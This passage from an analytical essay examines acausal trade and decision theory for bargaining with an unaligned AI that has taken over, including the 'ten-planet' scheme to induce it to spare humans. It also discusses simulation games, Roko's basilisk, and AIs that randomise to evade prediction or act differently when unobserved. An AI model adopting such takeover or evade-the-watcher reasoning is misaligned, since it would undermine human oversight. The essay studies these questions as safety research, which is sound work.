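Trading with a single simulator is worthwhile when qR > (1 − q)c. The reward R and the loss c are both effects of complying, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can comply without believing that its choice is linked to anyone else's, as long as it is unsure whether it is in a simulation.

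The statistician Radford Neal reaches a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He argues that a predictor could be fairly accurate just by using statistical patterns in what it knows about people, such as their age or grades. He thinks anyone facing such a predictor should take both boxes, even if EDT recommends taking one. But he argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious and can't tell whether it is the real person, CDT also recommends taking one box.

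This advice assumes that the simulated participant cares what the real one receives, either because it regards the real participant as itself or because it wishes that participant well. In a trade with simulators, the reward goes to the simulated agent, so even a selfish follower of CDT can have a reason to comply.

Neal's view weakens the case for trades without simulations. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles the case with a statistical predictor, and he recommends defecting. If he is right, an agent has little reason to take part in ECL, which requires no simulations. Greenblatt's suggestion of replacing simulations with accurate predictions might fail too, because an agent has no reason to wonder whether it is a prediction if predictions aren't conscious. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest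 that an agent should perhaps treat anything certain to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself, even if nobody is running a simulation.

### When causal reasoning matches the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about being simulated can reproduce the policy that would have looked best in advance. In one of their examples, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. They model it as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes only the opaque box.

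The real agent makes a choice whether the coin lands heads or tails, but the simulated agent makes one only on tails. An agent can calculate the probability that it is the simulated one in two ways. "Halfing" keeps the odds of heads and tails even and splits the probability of tails equally between the two agents, which gives 1/4. "Thirding" assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the three possibilities: the real agent on heads, the real agent on tails, and the simulated agent on tails.

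The choice between thirding and halfing can change the decision. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. Before the prediction, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and a policy of taking both is worth $650,000. For a follower of CDT who uses thirding, taking one box has a 1/3 chance of causing a gain of $1 million and a 2/3 chance of losing $400,000. The expected gain is about $67,000, so they take one box. A follower who uses halfing expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, so they take both.

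The same choice arises in the ten-planet scheme if only one civilisation exists. Suppose it has a 1% chance of success and would simulate ten takeovers if it succeeded. Thirding gives a young AI a probability of about 9.2% of being in a simulation, which is just enough to accept the offer. Halfing gives 1% no matter how many simulations the civilisation would run, so the AI refuses.

When all the dependence on the agent's choice comes from exact copies of the agent, a general form of thirding always makes the best advance policy acceptable to CDT. Other policies may be acceptable too, so the agent won't necessarily choose the best one. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of dependence by modelling them as simulations. For example, a woman's twin sister tends to cooperate when she does, but less reliably than an exact copy would. The woman can model her sister as running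 three simulations of her, then doing what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise.

The method requires that a small change in the agent's policy never causes a jump in how others respond. If there are jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being simulated can guarantee that CDT will accept the best policy. A simulator could create a jump by rewarding agents certain to comply and giving nothing to those with a 99.9% chance of complying.

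The model also takes as given what each outcome is worth to the agent and how everyone else's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. An agent that doesn't know what its simulator wants doesn't know how its reward depends on what it does. It can average over the possibilities, but the formal results don't supply the weights it would need.

### Games in which one player can simulate another

A simulator also has choices to make, so game theory applies. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. The company would earn more by making the AI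 defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides. If she always did this, the AI would always cooperate, but then she could save $7,000 by trusting it without checking. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides choose partly at random and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

- The AI defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts it without checking, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. If she simulates it first, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250.
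- Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company gets $25,000 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.

Both sides do better than they would without simulation, although there is another equilibrium in which Alice still refuses to invest.

Each side's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs. The company's 7% is what Alice pays for a simulation divided by what she would lose if the company cheated her. Alice's one in six is $25,000 divided by $150,000, the company's two possible gains. An agent that doesn't know its simulator's payoffs can't do this calculation.

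An agent dealing with unknown simulators may not know which of its acts would count as cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version of the game with two incompatible ways to cooperate, in which each player gains 25 if they both choose the same way and loses 999 if they don't. They also show that simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

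These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider an AI that can randomise unpredictably, so that a simulation reveals only how likely it is to cooperate. In their game, Alice gains $20,000 if she trusts the AI and it cooperates, loses $100,000 if it defects, and pays $2,000 for a simulation. Once she has paid, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than about 83% of the time, so the AI's owner has no reason to provide one that cooperates more often than that. But trusting such an AI gains Alice almost nothing on average, which is less than the $2,000 for the simulation, so she doesn't simulate it and the trade fails.

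Alice can sometimes avoid this if she can also make a smaller investment with less to lose. The owner then has to keep the AI cooperating about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to it. Someone simulating an AI to see whether it spares humans has a similar problem, because an AI in base reality may make a different random choice from its simulated copy. If the simulator gives the full reward whenever compliance is more likely than not, the AI has no reason to raise the probability much above 50%. Making the reward proportional to the probability of compliance would remove this temptation.

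In both games only one side runs simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two AIs that watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it. If the simulated AIs have no simulation to watch, the AIs that have watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect.

The researchers therefore let the simulated AIs watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device won't run another. Whatever an AI has seen, it then has a 99% chance of being simulated. Suppose each AI cooperates unless it has seen a defection, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between copies. Cooperating is then clearly better than defecting. An AI that defects has a 1% chance of being real and gaining $50, and a 99% chance of being simulated, in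 which case the AIs above it also defect and the real AI gets $1 instead of $100.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. The arrangement can enforce unfair terms as well as fair ones. For example, one AI might have to accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by ten.

The AIs in this model know the payoffs and how the device works, and they care only about what happens in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues point out that their situation is quite unlike that of a human wondering whether the world is a simulation. The AIs are unsure only of their place in a world they understand, while a human who turned out to be simulated would have to rethink what the world is like.

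### Why a simulator would pay

A simulator whose simulation has finished is in much the same position as an AI that knows it is real. It already knows what the agent did, and it can't affect any base reality beyond its reach. CDT gives it no reason to keep its side of the trade unless it suspects that someone is simulating it to see whether it will. Davidson's rule against free riding relies on this suspicion.

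EDT can give the simulator a reason to pay if paying is good evidence that AIs in other branches are sparing people. But if only one history is real, and humans have won in it, there are no such AIs. UDT can recommend paying even then, because before anyone knew who would win, a policy of paying may have offered the best chance of survival. The table compares the three theories, assuming that the human winners are not in a simulation and care only about saving people from AIs.

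| Who is deciding | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that may be in a simulation | Complies if the reward is large enough | Complies if the reward is large enough | Complies if the reward is large enough |
| An AI that knows it is in base reality | Refuses | Complies if this is good enough evidence that others will serve its goals | Complies if this policy looked best beforehand |
| Human winners who know that other branches exist | Don't pay | Pay if this is good enough evidence that AIs elsewhere spare people | Pay if this policy looked best beforehand |
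| Human winners who know that only one history is real | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay if this policy looked best beforehand |

An AI that follows CDT can't expect simulators who also follow CDT to deliver the reward. If only a tenth of the simulators who make an offer would honor it, the reward has to be ten times as large.

Followers of CDT can sometimes solve this kind of problem by committing in advance. The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two followers of CDT who can read each other's code can both submit this program and cooperate. A simulator can read the agent's code, but the agent can't read the simulator's, so it can't check whether the simulator has committed to keeping its side of the trade.

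People who don't yet know whether they will win also have a causal reason to commit themselves. If an AI defeats them, it can study what they did beforehand, and a binding promise would be evidence that civilisations like theirs keep their side of the bargain when they win. The promise would then cause the AI to treat them better. But the promise has to bind them even if they win, when they no longer need the AI's mercy.

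### Can people bind their successors?

Several people disputed this in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised Matolcsi not to commit to the ten-planet scheme, because acausal trade could be dangerous. He thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully once they had powerful AI, and to carry out the scheme if it still seemed good.

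Matolcsi worried that this promise was too weak. A million years after a human victory, he would no longer be afraid for the people he loves, and he might have become a utilitarian who saw honoring the trade as a waste. He wanted his present self to be able to tell his future self to honor it anyway. He agreed that an unconditional promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail, and suggested promising to honor the trade if its pros and cons still looked roughly as they did in 2024 and no serious new drawbacks had appeared.

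Wei Dai objected that nothing people do today can bind their successors. If a child promised to spend all the money they would ever have on comic books and action figures, they would ignore the promise as an adult. He also thought the argument for sparing humans is much weaker if the AI doesn't know whether the winners will keep the bargain.

One commenter replied that the AI would put the chance of payment at 50% and would still want the deal. An AI that gives itself an even chance of being in a simulation should accept the ten-planet offer if the chance of payment is above 10%. But the 50% figure is based only on ignorance, and Wei Dai had offered a reason to think the winners would break their promise.

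Matolcsi conceded that the promise wouldn't bind anyone, but he thought the comparison with a child helped his case. A child who solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of their future wealth on action figures would usually keep the promise if they grew up to be rich. With a fortune of $10 billion, keeping it would cost only $100.

Wei Dai answered that additional money matters less and less to rich people today, partly because they run out of good ways to use it, whereas future utilitarians could keep turning resources into whatever they valued most. One hundred-millionth of 10²² stars is still 100 trillion stars, and they could use them all. He agreed that people today might keep such a promise out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, but he doubted that future people would feel this way.

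His objection is strong against a promise made on behalf of everyone who will share in the victory, but weaker against Matolcsi's fallback, in which a few people who lived through the danger give from their own shares. Another participant said he had known some adults to make this kind of promise to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who said they would keep one.

UDT seems to avoid the need for a binding promise, because its followers do what they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to do, but this works only as long as they keep following it. Anthony DiGiovanni asked Wei Dai why a future self would follow UDT if it wouldn't keep a promise. Wei Dai said that a future self would follow UDT only if it still seemed right, and that he no longer fully endorsed the theory himself, though he knew of no better one.

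They then discussed a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him from a cash machine in town. Once in town, the traveller is better off keeping the money. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act for the sake of possibilities that didn't come about. Wei Dai found it puzzling that the traveller in the desert would want to overrule his later self, who knows more. A human winner who decides not to pay is in the same position as the traveller in town.

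People could try to bind their successors by building UDT into the AIs that carry out their wishes. These AIs might then follow it forever. Wei Dai liked this even less than committing himself to UDT, presumably because any mistakes in it would become permanent.

### Threats and disputes over the price

A simulator could also threaten to punish agents who refuse. Under CDT, threats and offers work the same way, because avoiding a punishment and receiving a reward are both effects of complying. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason like this. He admits that others could then exploit that AI too.

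An agent can protect itself with a policy of refusing all threats. Threats take resources to carry out, and a simulator gains nothing by threatening an agent who will refuse anyway. Simulators can learn an agent's policy by running its mind, so the policy should discourage them from making threats. This would also help an agent that doesn't know who its simulator is. In the earlier example of cancellation, 30% of simulators rewarded an act with 10 and 30% penalised it by the same amount. The rewards and penalties cancelled out, and the agent expected to lose 0.5. If all the penalties were threats, and the policy removed them, it would expect to gain 1.0.

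The policy wouldn't stop simulators who punish an act because they think it deserves punishment, whether or not this changes anyone's behaviour. The agent must also be able to tell threats from offers. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies would see the ten-planet scheme as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi disagreed because, under his rules, even an AI that refuses should be better off for having existed. To judge who is right in a particular case, the agent has to know how the simulator would have treated it without the demand, and it can only guess at this if it doesn't know who the simulator is.

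Roko's basilisk is an example of a threat of this kind. In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it, perhaps by torturing simulations of them. The fear of punishment was supposed to make people help. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made the idea famous. But once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped, so it has a reason to punish only if people in the past could predict the punishment and would give in to the threat. They would also have to know which AI would punish what. A different AI might punish people for helping its rival, or for giving in to threats at all, and nobody today can predict either AI well enough to know which to obey.

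Even honest traders may fail to agree on terms. Suppose an AI would lose one planet by sparing humans, and human winners would give it up to 100 planets in return. Any number in between benefits both sides, so each has a reason to commit itself to a favourable number before learning what the other will demand. If the AI insists on at least 80 planets and the winners refuse to give more than ten, there is no trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that UDT doesn't solve this problem. Two agents who both refuse to let the other's demand influence them may still make incompatible demands.

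Yudkowsky has suggested that each side start with what it considers fair and then make a series of further offers. Each offer is worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other side too, so neither gains by starting with an unfair demand. They should eventually meet at a deal that is better than conflict. The essay objects that a party confident that the other will back down may refuse to take part. An agent that doesn't know its simulator also has no offers to respond to, so it would have to predict them, along with what the simulator considers fair.

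### How secure acausal trade is

In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Wei Dai doubted that any existing decision theory is secure enough to derive acausal trade from. He added that even if it is possible, whoever is simulating us may follow a theory that rules it out, or the trade may take too much effort to be worthwhile.

Davidson wasn't very sure of acausal trade himself, but he thought someone who had studied decision theory for long enough could be, just as people can know that murder is wrong without solving ethics. As he understood it, EDT and UDT both support acausal trade at first sight, and even CDT supports trade based on simulations, so it is enough for some powerful agents to follow any one of these theories. Fear of threats might lead most civilisations to avoid such trade, but he found it hard to believe that none would take part.

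Wei Dai replied that people are bad at listing all the plausible answers to a philosophical question. Nobody thought of updatelessness, for example, in the first half century of decision theory. He also wouldn't defer much to those who have thought most about acausal trade, because people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite ideas, as followers of Communism and Objectivism have been.

Davidson's argument works better for agents than for simulators. An agent that may be in a simulation can have reason to comply under all three theories, so it needn't decide which is right. But the agent will probably get nothing if its simulator follows CDT and doesn't expect anyone to be watching. The agent can allow for this by estimating what share of simulators would give the reward. If the reward is large enough, complying is worthwhile even when that share is small.

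Wei Dai's doubt would be easier to settle if we knew precisely how much one agent's choice reveals about the choice of an agent with a very different position and way of thinking. Applying EDT requires an answer whenever the two sides aren't copies, and nobody has a general one yet.

It would also help to know which theories powerful agents tend to follow. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no clear reason to expect agents who follow acausal theories to gain more resources than others, and cites evidence that some methods of training AI favour behaviour like CDT's in problems like Newcomb's. Researchers could put AI systems in the position of the traveller in town by giving them a benefit that depended on a prediction that they would pay, then asking for the money. If most refused to pay, even when the stakes were real and they believed nobody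 was watching, an AI deciding whether to spare humans would have less reason to expect its ten planets.
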